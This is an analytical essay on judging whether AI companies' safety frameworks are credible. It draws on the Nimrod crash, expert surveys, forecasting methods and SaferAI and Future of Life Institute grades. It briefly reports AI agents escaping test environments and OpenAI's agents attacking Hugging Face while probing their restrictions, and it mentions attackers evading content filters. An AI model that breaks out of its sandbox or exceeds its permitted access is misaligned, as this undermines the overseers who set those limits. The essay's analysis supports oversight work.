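In September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and touched a very hot air duct. Design changes made decades earlier had created this danger, and the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, should have identified it.

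*The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned investigation by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated its safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented its work as finished when it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. According to the review, QinetiQ, the company meant to provide independent advice, supported the work without having read the reports.

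In 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod, but those in charge treated this warning as an isolated event instead of asking what it meant for the whole fleet.

One crash can't show how often safety cases fail, and nobody knows how many accidents other safety cases have prevented. But the Nimrod crash does show that the confirmation bias Leveson worries about can persist despite a formal method, an experienced manufacturer and a paid independent adviser. A grader who had counted these features would have given the Nimrod's safety case a good mark. The grader would have learned more by asking how many hazards were still open and whether the adviser had read the analysis, and both questions would be just as useful for assessing an AI company.

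### What carries over to AI

Evidence from one industry applies to another only if the conditions that produced the result are present in both. If a measure's effect depends on some condition $z$, such as whether inspectors can impose fines, its average effect in AI would be

$$\text{effect in AI} = \sum_z \text{effect}(z) \times P_{\text{AI}}(z)$$

where $P_{\text{AI}}(z)$ is how often each condition occurs in AI. Where AI has a condition that no study has covered, one of the effects is missing and nobody can calculate the total. This happens a lot.

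It is hard to measure whether a policy prevents a rare harm. The accident study covered 304 accidents over 23,780 plant-years, and its main result was still only marginally significant. The twelve AI companies that had published frameworks by the end of 2025 would take nearly 2,000 years to provide as many company-years. Researchers could instead study more frequent problems, such as agents that break out of a test environment, but success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents while doing nothing for pollution, and an AI company could similarly halve its minor incidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

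Coglianese and Lazer recommend planning rules partly because companies can adapt a plan to new technology faster than a government can rewrite a list of required equipment. This argument is probably stronger for AI than for meat. Slow review would be a problem, though. If a regulator took five years to examine a plan, the models it covered would no longer be in use.

A much bigger difference is that AI companies face adversaries who, unlike the bacteria a food company guards against, can look for gaps in a safety plan. Suppose there are ten equally common routes to some harm and a company closes nine of them. The risk of accidental harm falls by 90 per cent, but the risk from attackers who can easily switch to the tenth route may hardly fall at all. Effect sizes from chemical plants or hospitals are therefore no guide to how well a framework prevents deliberate misuse. They are more relevant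 to mistakes, like the misconfigured tests that let Anthropic's models into other organisations' systems. The case of OpenAI's agents falls somewhere in between, since they weren't trying to harm Hugging Face but did look for ways around their restrictions.

Adversaries also complicate the case for openness. King and Lenox could carry out their study because US law makes chemical plants publish their emissions, but publishing exactly how a filter works could help people get past it. Outside experts can still examine the filter in confidence, but the public then has to trust the experts.

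King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which greatly reduced the risk of accidents, according to one detailed study. They point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that a government regulator backed the industry's body. Twice, that body gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

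Frontier AI has few companies, but they compete fiercely. Its outside assessors mostly work by agreement with the company, whereas the state sent California's workplace inspectors, so the 9 per cent fall in injuries is not an estimate of what an invited assessor would achieve. Andrew King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks on compliance, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

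Despite these differences, the warning about self-assessment carries over to AI better than any of the numbers do, because it depends on incentives rather than chemistry. If outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, a careless company gains as much from publishing a framework as a careful one does, and spends less. The lessons from Ontario and the Nimrod also carry over, because they concern how people treat a form they have to fill in. A grader can apply them by asking for evidence that somebody outside the team saw a safeguard in use, and by giving little credit for a signature from a reviewer who can't say what they checked.

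## How much is expert agreement worth as evidence?

Experts can judge parts of a framework that no experiment or accident record covers. Alaga and colleagues still rank expert opinion below empirical evidence, partly because experts can be biased. They think broad agreement would suggest that a framework represents the state of the art, but that even a full consensus would be only weak evidence that the framework works.

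Expert consensus can also be wrong. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed obvious that suppressing them would save lives. Cardiologists broadly agreed on this, but nobody had tested whether the drugs reduced deaths. When researchers finally ran a large randomised trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

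### What an expert thinks and what an expert has seen

Medicine now tries to separate experts' opinions from the evidence behind them. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, doesn't count expert opinion as a type of evidence. An opinion is an interpretation of evidence, so a panel writing a guideline should ask what evidence the opinion is based on.

Suppose a disease is too rare for a trial. If a doctor says "I have treated 40 patients with this drug and two had a serious reaction", that is evidence about the drug's safety, although it is weak because doctors forget cases and there is no control group. A panel can add up such counts from every doctor, as long as no two doctors count the same patients, but it can't add up opinions like "I think this drug is safe" in the same way.

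Graders of AI frameworks could copy this by separating experts' opinions from the evidence they report. A security researcher's view that a filter is adequate is an opinion, but a report of attacking it for 40 hours and getting through twice is evidence and belongs under the rubric's second indicator. The separation also prevents double counting. If twenty experts approve of a framework because they have all read the same trial, their approval adds only their judgement that this one trial was sound and relevant.

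### When agreement is informative

Expert agreement is stronger evidence when the experts know about the particular link in the causal pathway they are judging. A virologist may know whether a laboratory protocol would work but not how easily somebody could get past a filter. Few people know every link in a biological threat, so most experts asked whether the whole framework is credible have to guess about most of it.

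The question put to experts also has to be precise. Two experts could both answer yes to "Is this framework credible?" even if one puts the yearly risk at one in ten thousand and the other puts it at one in a hundred and considers that tolerable. It would be better to ask for the probability that, if the company follows the current version of its framework for the next twelve months, its models will contribute to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Experts who have made many such forecasts and learned the results deserve more weight than those who haven't.

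Independence is harder to arrange. Suppose each expert's estimate is the truth plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two experts have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ estimates then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

With independent errors the variance would be just $\sigma^2/n$, so the panel carries as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

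independent experts. With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is $50/15.7 \approx 3.2$. Inviting another 450 would raise it only to 3.3, and no panel, however large, could get past $1/\rho \approx 3.33$. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth 5.3. A small panel from different fields can therefore be more useful than a large one from the same circle, provided its members know enough about the subject. Alaga and colleagues suggest more than 20 participants for a survey, and at a correlation of 0.3 that already provides almost all the information there is to get.

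The 0.3 is an assumption, but the true figure is unlikely to be close to zero, because experts in a small field read the same papers and often work together. For example, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* thanks Ezra Karger, Seth Donoughe and James Black, who also worked on *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It also thanks Joe Torres, who co-wrote the laboratory trial of novices. Talking to other specialists probably improved the work, but if all three publications reached the same conclusion, a grader shouldn't count them as three independent opinions.

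### Agreement that companies should do something

The best-known survey of the field dates from spring 2023, a few months before the first company published a framework. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 leading experts to rate 50 practices for companies trying to build AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks, and 51 (55.4 per cent) responded.

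On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed that companies should adopt a given practice, and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test models for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit them. Even the least popular practice, notifying other companies before deploying a powerful model, had about three times as many supporters as opponents, though many respondents were neutral or unsure.

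Experts' support for these practices in the survey is not an endorsement of the safety frameworks that later included many of them. It is much easier to judge whether a company should do something than whether doing it keeps risk acceptable. A practice can be worth adopting even if it removes only a tenth of the risk. For example, everyone could agree that Birch, the invented company with the leaky filter, should have a filter, including the people who know how to get past it.

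Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised the level of agreement. People who support "third-party model audits" may have very different audits in mind. Respondents gave about 45 ratings each in a median of 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per rating, and weren't asked for their reasons. This was reasonable for a survey meant to find practices worth developing further, but it isn't a way to check a causal pathway.

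Expert agreement was also a poor guide to where the next problem would come from. On a scale from −2 to 2, assessing risks before deployment scored 1.9, while treating internal deployments like external ones scored only 1.0. Three years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of a model the company never planned to release. A grader who looked only for the most popular practices would not have checked how a framework handled internal deployments, though one incident doesn't prove that the experts had their priorities wrong.

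### Agreement about how much risk remains

In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, participants estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years by spreading 100 percentage points across them. They did this first assuming that nobody adds further AI-specific safeguards, and then assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as a total surveillance state.

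With these pragmatic efforts, the average probability of a catastrophe fell from 21 to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17 to 7 per cent for competition between AI developers. But it stayed at 5 per cent or more for all 24 risks. A 5 per cent chance over five years is about 1 per cent a year if spread evenly. Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10 per cent chance over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks in other fields.

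The experts appear to agree that realistic safeguards do not keep risk acceptable, but the study wasn't designed to assess safeguards, and its descriptions of them were deliberately brief. Someone who thinks Anthropic's safeguards are excellent but expects other companies to have none might give the same answer as someone who thinks all safeguards are useless. Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't ask which measures would work.

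The averages can also hide a lot of disagreement. A mean of 12 per cent could come from a panel where everyone says 12, or from one where four fifths say 2 per cent and one fifth say 52. The experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. They rated only the risks they claimed expertise in, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. People who specialise in a risk may also be unusually worried about it. Of the 826 people the researchers could trace from invitation to response, 20 per cent completed the survey.

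*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute report based on a survey from May and June 2026, gives a rough check on these numbers. Its median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If the risk is constant, that is about 18 per cent over five years. Yet Saeri's panel gave a higher probability, 21 per cent, to a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median, and from intangible harms, which only Saeri and colleagues counted. Still, the two large panels' answers are hard to reconcile, so neither figure should decide whether a framework meets its tolerance.

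### How far would safeguards lower the risk?

Williams and colleagues studied a question closer to the one a grader needs answered. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then asked how the answer would change if AI models gained certain abilities and if companies and governments took certain precautions.

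According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises the study, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year. It rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 per cent with safeguards. On these medians, the safeguards removed

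$$\frac{1.25 - 0.4}{1.25 - 0.3} \approx 0.89$$

or 89 per cent of the added risk. This is much more useful than a vote on whether safeguards are a good idea, because a grader can compare the remaining 0.1 percentage points with a stated tolerance. If the tolerance for added risk is one in a thousand a year, the result is right on the line.

Even so, a company can't credit its framework with the whole 89 per cent. The safeguards in this scenario included protection against jailbreaks on models that stay on company servers and a law requiring firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, but a company controls only its own model. The experts also had to assume that the protections were in place, so their estimates leave out the chance that an evaluation misses the dangerous ability and the company never switches them on. Subtracting medians is also only approximate, because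 the median expert may be a different person on each question.

### How accurate have the experts been?

Some of these forecasts have already turned out to be wrong. Most of the experts in the study by Williams and colleagues, who were answering a question about their own field, thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested it in April 2025, at least five years earlier than those experts expected.

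Experts have also overestimated the danger. In a later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the laboratory trial in which novices tried to complete three core virology tasks. The median forecast, made before the results were known, was that AI would more than double the success rate.

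| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts had expected high test scores later than they came and practical help sooner, so a grader can't correct their forecasts by moving them all in the same direction. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they find the tasks easy and forget how hard they are for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that generalists are always better forecasters.

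Forecasts of how people would react to new evidence may be unreliable too. Williams and colleagues' median expert said the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 1.5 per cent if AI matched the top virologists on a test. Parry and colleagues asked a very similar question months after o3 had matched them, and the median answer was still 0.3 per cent. The two panels differed, and members of the second may have doubted that the test mattered, but the gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on such forecasts.

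Forecasters improve when they quickly find out whether they were right, as they often do in epidemics. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes three studies in which people tended to predict case numbers better than mathematical models did. In the two studies on COVID-19, however, the combined models predicted deaths better than people did. In another study, experts and laypeople underestimated the UK's COVID-19 epidemic, but the experts were more accurate.

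Nobody gets this kind of practice with AI-enabled catastrophes. A year without one is almost as likely if the yearly risk is 1.5 per cent as if it is 0.3 per cent, so an expert can be wrong by a factor of five for a whole career without finding out.

### Who pays the experts

Many of the people who know most about AI companies' safeguards work for those companies. In the 2023 survey, 25 of the 51 respondents came from AI companies, and those 25 supported the 50 practices more strongly on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16). The statistical test for this difference treated every rating as independent, although each person gave about 45, so the difference is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

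Company staff gave lower scores to two practices that could delay a release, although neither difference was statistically significant. They scored pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities at 1.4, against 1.9 for other respondents, and notifying a government before deployment at 0.5, against 1.5 for academics. Self-interest would explain the lower scores, but so would practical knowledge of how difficult these measures are. However, company staff were more willing than outsiders to have rival companies scrutinise each other, which a wish to protect their employers doesn't easily explain.

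A conflict of interest weakens praise more than it weakens criticism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee would praise 90 per cent of frameworks that work and 70 per cent of those that don't, and criticise the rest. The employee's praise then raises the odds that a framework works by a factor of $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.3$, whereas criticism lowers them by a factor of $0.3/0.1 = 3$. An independent reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 4 in either direction, so the employee's criticism is almost as informative as the reviewer's.

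Outsiders can have interests too. People who have built a career on AI risk may find it hard to conclude that a risk is small, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. Only nine of their participants worked at frontier AI companies, so company bias is less of a concern, but the panel also had little inside knowledge of how the safeguards perform. A sensible compromise would be to report insiders' and outsiders' estimates separately, and to ask insiders mainly what they have observed.

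### The Delphi method

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, which Alaga and colleagues also recommend as one way to apply their rubric. Experts first answer separately and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the answers and the anonymous reasons, and the experts can revise their answers. The organisers can repeat this until the answers settle, though the experts don't have to reach consensus.

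This is good at clearing up misunderstandings. Somebody who took "catastrophic" to mean a thousand deaths can correct the mistake in the next round, and somebody who overlooked an important argument gets to read it. Anonymity also makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor. The version in the rubric adds a workshop, which removes some of this protection, and Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may move towards the views of the "leading" experts instead of the strongest arguments.

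Experts on a panel can converge without learning anything about the risk. If every expert moves halfway towards the group's average after the first round, the spread of opinion halves while the average stays the same, and the panel looks twice as certain. Graders should therefore ask for the first-round answers as well as the final ones, and for the reasons experts gave for changing them.

In Parry and colleagues' follow-up survey, the median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after forecasters saw the results of the laboratory trial, and the range of opinion narrowed considerably. The forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, so it isn't clear how much of the new consensus came from the trial and how much from seeing what the others thought.

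### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can estimate well. Alongside the real questions, experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each one, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth should have a 5 per cent chance of being below the low value, 50 per cent below the middle one and 95 per cent below the high one.

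These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. Call these shares $p_i$, and let $s_i$ be the shares the expert actually achieves over $N$ questions. Cooke's method calculates

$$2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck (approximately, from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

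Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten test questions. The true answer falls outside Ana's low-to-high range twice, once on each side, and the other eight are split evenly above and below her middle value. Her calibration score is about 0.83. Ben is more confident and gives narrower ranges, but the true answer falls outside them six times, three on each side, and his score is about 0.002. Even if his narrow ranges count for twice as much as hers, Ana gets more than 99 per cent of the combined weight, compared with half in an ordinary average.

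The method corrects for overconfidence and undeserved reputations, and a grader of safety frameworks could find suitable test questions, such as unpublished results from uplift trials or attacks on filters. But performance on those questions has to predict performance on the real question, and nobody can check whether it does for rare disasters.

Parry and colleagues came close to testing this idea. They ranked forecasters on 12 laboratory questions with known answers and looked at the best 15. Those forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for all forecasters. More importantly, the best 15 still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, about a 70-fold difference.

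Neither method can supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. If none of the experts has thought of a particular route to harm, a Delphi study will produce agreement that leaves it out, and Cooke's method will give the most weight to whoever estimates the other routes best.

### When there is no experiment to run

Some links in a causal pathway can only be estimated by judgement. No ethical trial could measure how many groups would try to build a biological weapon if it became easier, or how hard a hostile state would work to steal a model. Quantitative risk modellers need numbers for these links and usually get them from experts. A manager who approves a release without consulting experts is still guessing about these links, probably without writing the guess down.

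Experts can be valuable when a decision has to be made before the data are available. In mid-March 2020, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, researchers averaged the forecasts of a group of experts. According to *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the combined forecast gave a 66 per cent chance of more than 100,000 US deaths by the end of the year, and a 46 per cent chance of more than 250,000. Later that month, a computer model that the federal government used predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The actual toll for the year was about 350,000.

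This is a good case for asking experts early, though these experts had advantages that AI experts lack. They knew how earlier epidemics had developed and could already see what was happening in Italy and China. It is also only one success, and people are more likely to remember the expert panels that turned out to be right.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a more general argument for using such estimates. It relies on a forecasting tournament in which 170 participants, half superforecasters and half subject experts, discussed their forecasts first within their own groups and then together. The paper calls the results "probably the best that currently exist in the world", but acknowledges that they may be wrong. Being the best available is a fair reason to prefer them to one person's guess when a decision can't wait, but a weaker reason to accept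 a framework, because the best available estimate may still be bad and a company can usually wait before it releases a model.

Experts are probably more useful for finding flaws in a framework than for voting on whether it is credible. If a specialist explains how an attacker could get past a filter, others can test the method, and the specialist's reputation then no longer matters. One objection confirmed this way should outweigh any number of approvals.

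### What disagreement reveals

In the same tournament, biological risk experts and superforecasters remained far apart. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the experts' median probability of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was 3 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for the superforecasters. The gap was largest for human extinction from engineered pathogens, the event that both groups had the least evidence about. The experts' median was 1 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.01 per cent.

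When expert estimates are as far apart as 1 and 0.01 per cent, even the method of averaging matters. Their arithmetic mean is about 0.5 per cent, and their geometric mean is 0.1 per cent. A framework could pass or fail a tolerance of 0.2 per cent depending on which mean the grader chose.

When experts disagree, it helps to find out what kind of disagreement they have. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements about facts, such as who is exposed to a risk, from disagreements about values, such as how much responsibility a company should bear for harm that others cause with its products. Better evidence could settle disagreements about facts, but it can't settle how many deaths a regulator should accept. If experts all expect the same risk but differ over whether to accept it, they aren't disagreeing about the framework's causal story.

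Other experts disagree about the quality of the existing evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on whether AI increases biological risk and found it young, often speculative, and limited in its methods. Someone who accepts that criticism can reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same studies than a worried colleague does. Asking both for a probability would record their disagreement without explaining it, but asking what result would change their minds might lead to a useful experiment.

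This has already happened in biology. Experts had long disagreed about how much the need for hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from written instructions, limits what novices can do. The laboratory trial tested part of that question. After seeing the result, 35 of the 65 forecasters who took the follow-up survey changed their estimate of outbreak risk, and 26 of them lowered it.

A grader should report the range of expert opinion and the reasons behind it, as well as the average. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. If a regulator would accept a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the first group thinks the risk is already at least twenty times below that limit, and the second thinks it is at least ten times above it.

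## Who grades frameworks today, and do the grades measure credibility?

Alaga and colleagues suggest applying their rubric through a survey, a Delphi study or an audit. In a survey, which takes the fewest resources, independent experts read each framework, grade it on every criterion and give their reasons. A Delphi study adds a discussion, after which the experts can revise their grades. In both, the graders rely mostly on public information. An alert reader of the policy at Birch, the invented company whose filter blocks 500 pathogen names, might guess that the filter is easy to get around, but couldn't measure how often it fails from the policy alone.

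Auditors could measure a framework's credibility by reading confidential documents, interviewing key staff, and running or watching safety tests at the company's offices. Alaga and colleagues expect this access to help particularly with grading credibility and the criteria for adherence. However, an audit takes longer, probably costs more and depends on the company's cooperation. Auditors would probably also have to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public might get a grade without the evidence behind it.

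The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in the rubric. The rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company that gets an E for credibility learns that it has a problem but not how to fix it. The grades are hard to tell apart, especially in the middle of the scale, where a C means "notable" areas for improvement and a D means "major" ones. The criteria may leave out something important, and few people have the expertise to judge credibility. One person's interpretation can also matter a lot on a small panel. If one of five graders gives an E instead of a B, the average drops by more than half a grade.

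The paper grades only five made-up frameworks, as an example, and none gets better than a D for credibility. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the review by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, still described the rubric as proposed but not applied. The published grades for real frameworks come from other schemes.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score runs from 0 per cent, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100 per cent, if it meets the highest possible standard. The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores, along with suggestions for improvement, so readers can see where they disagree.

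Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. G42 came third with 24, though SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score 54 per cent. Companies could therefore improve a lot by copying each other, without waiting for new research.

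But as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, the scores measure whether a framework describes the right processes, not whether those processes are any good. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. Birch would score well on several criteria because it has a numerical threshold, names its safeguard in advance and has auditors visit every year.

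The way SaferAI adds up the scores also differs from the way a causal chain works. The overall score is the average of four parts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{identification} + \text{analysis} + \text{treatment} + \text{governance}}{4}$$

Anthropic's score is the average of its scores on four parts, $(26 + 21 + 41 + 49)/4 \approx 34$ per cent. A framework with full marks on three parts and zero on treatment, the part that covers safeguards, would score 75 per cent, more than twice as much. In a causal chain, a framework without safeguards would fail however good its other parts were.

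The governance part mostly concerns what the rubric calls adherence and assurance. If a company with the median governance score of 20 per cent adopted all of its peers' best governance provisions, that score would rise to 75 per cent and its overall score would rise by almost 14 points. Its staff might then be more likely to follow the framework, but its filters would work no better.

A low score shows that a company hasn't written down a justification. It doesn't measure danger, because a company with weak models and a thin policy may pose much less risk than one with very capable models and a detailed policy. The researchers acknowledge that they may underrate companies that do more than they disclose and overrate those that don't keep their promises.

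Some of the low scores are still informative about credibility. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, and without one nobody can say what the framework has to achieve. None scored above 10 per cent on having a process to find unidentified kinds of risk. A good score on either would show only that the company had written something relevant, but a score near zero means that a grader has almost nothing to assess.

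### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on experts' overall judgement instead of a points system. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute compiled evidence on nine companies and gave it to a panel of seven, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The panellists graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Not every panellist graded every area, and each could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

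Five of the nine companies had published a framework, and SaferAI had scored all five:

| Company | SaferAI: overall score | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings are almost the same, but they aren't independent. The institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so if SaferAI overlooked something, the panel may well have overlooked it too. The rankings also covered different versions of some policies. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by the time the panel met, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause. Anthropic still came first, although one panellist thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

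The other four companies had no framework to grade. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, scored only slightly higher. A framework that doesn't exist can't be credible, so these grades must partly reflect how seriously a company seems to take safety.

Small differences between the grades probably mean little. Suppose that panellists' grades for a company typically differ from one another by 0.7 of a grade point, measured as a standard deviation. If seven people grade two companies independently, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

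$$0.7 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{7}} \approx 0.37$$

The 0.4-point gap between Anthropic's B− and OpenAI's C+ could easily be due to chance. The true error may be smaller, because a strict panellist is strict with both companies, or larger, because fewer than seven people may have graded this area. Publishing the individual grades without names would let readers check.

The framework grade also leaves out some of the best evidence for credibility. The institute counts uplift trials under risk assessment, a separate area, and reports that no company had run one on the flagship models in the index. A company that ran an excellent trial could raise its risk assessment grade without raising its framework grade, even though the trial might support the framework's main assumption. The institute also can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

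The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, though this affects the grade for information sharing, not frameworks. Outside experts assign the grades, but the institute chooses the experts and compiles the evidence. A reader who distrusts its position can check the evidence, which the institute publishes in full, and pay less attention to the letter grades.

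### Do frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer are harsher in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed five frameworks, none later than March 2025, and argue that a sound risk policy would require estimating the total risk to society and stopping the work if that risk were too high. They wrote the paper for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, though the series presents its authors' views and not the institute's.

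To make such an estimate, a company would have to ask how likely it is to overlook a dangerous ability, to miss the ability in testing, or to have no adequate safeguard for it. In an invented example, if each of these failures had a 10 per cent chance, given that the earlier steps went well, the company would deal with a dangerous ability successfully only about 73 per cent of the time ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$). None of the five frameworks described a process for producing such probabilities. Companies that discuss only the threats they have listed in effect assume that the rest of the risk is negligible.

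Collman and colleagues' best example comes from Anthropic's old policy, in which the company promised a compelling case that the threats it wasn't evaluating posed no substantial risk. But the same policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because Anthropic didn't understand their risk well enough, which, as Collman and colleagues point out, is no reason to think the risk is small.

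They also think that companies confuse what they have measured with what is true. Meta wrote, for instance, that its thresholds prompt particular measures, but the measures follow only if Meta's tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Meta's wording leaves out false negatives, where a model has reached a threshold but the tests miss it. A reader who doesn't notice this gap will think the policy protects against more than it does.

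Their demand for a number covering unknown threats is harder to meet. They reply that even a guess is useful because other people can criticise it, and that companies have commercial reasons to avoid producing one. That is true, but a company could guess a very small number and nobody could refute it. A better start would be to count how many serious incidents fell outside the company's written threat models. If four out of ten did, the company would have little basis for assuming that those models cover nearly all the risk.

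Parts of the critique are out of date. Anthropic now publishes an overall risk assessment, and OpenAI says it estimates probabilities for most of its risk categories. However, neither has published a maximum acceptable probability, and SaferAI's scores support the complaint about unknown threats.

Defenders of frameworks mostly don't claim the current ones are adequate. Alaga and colleagues expect the first version of any framework to be insufficient and want companies to keep refining it, with outside criticism serving a role like peer review. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field, and suggest current frameworks may work better as internal tools for improving risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

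Some evidence supports this more modest claim. Anthropic activated expensive safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra after deciding the model might be Critical. Neither company needed a complete estimate of the risks to act.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a framework lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and that the public would tolerate 0.1 per cent. Abolishing the framework would be foolish because it halves the risk, but it isn't credible because the remaining risk is ten times what the public would tolerate. Defenders compare the risk under the framework with the risk if the company carried on without one. Collman and colleagues compare it with the risk if nobody built superintelligence at all, because they think building it with today's understanding would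 most likely end in disaster.

The critics have the better argument on credibility, because a framework has to keep risk acceptable, not just make things somewhat safer. The chance to refine frameworks is a good reason to keep working on them, but refinement depends on surviving the failures that companies learn from. Some of the harms these policies cover could be irreversible, and Stelling and colleagues give this as a reason AI companies may need to be more proactive than other industries were.

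The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious than either side and treats the effectiveness of frameworks as uncertain. Regulators can't conclude from this that frameworks fail, but a company that asks the public to rely on its framework needs evidence that the framework works.

### What inside access adds

People who read published policies can find contradictions and missing arguments, but they can't test most of a company's claims because the evidence isn't in the policy. At Birch, an assessor with access to conversation records could count how often users got help by describing a pathogen without naming it. The assessor could also learn from test logs that the company had repeated an evaluation until it got a convenient score, and from interviews that managers had overruled a worried biologist.

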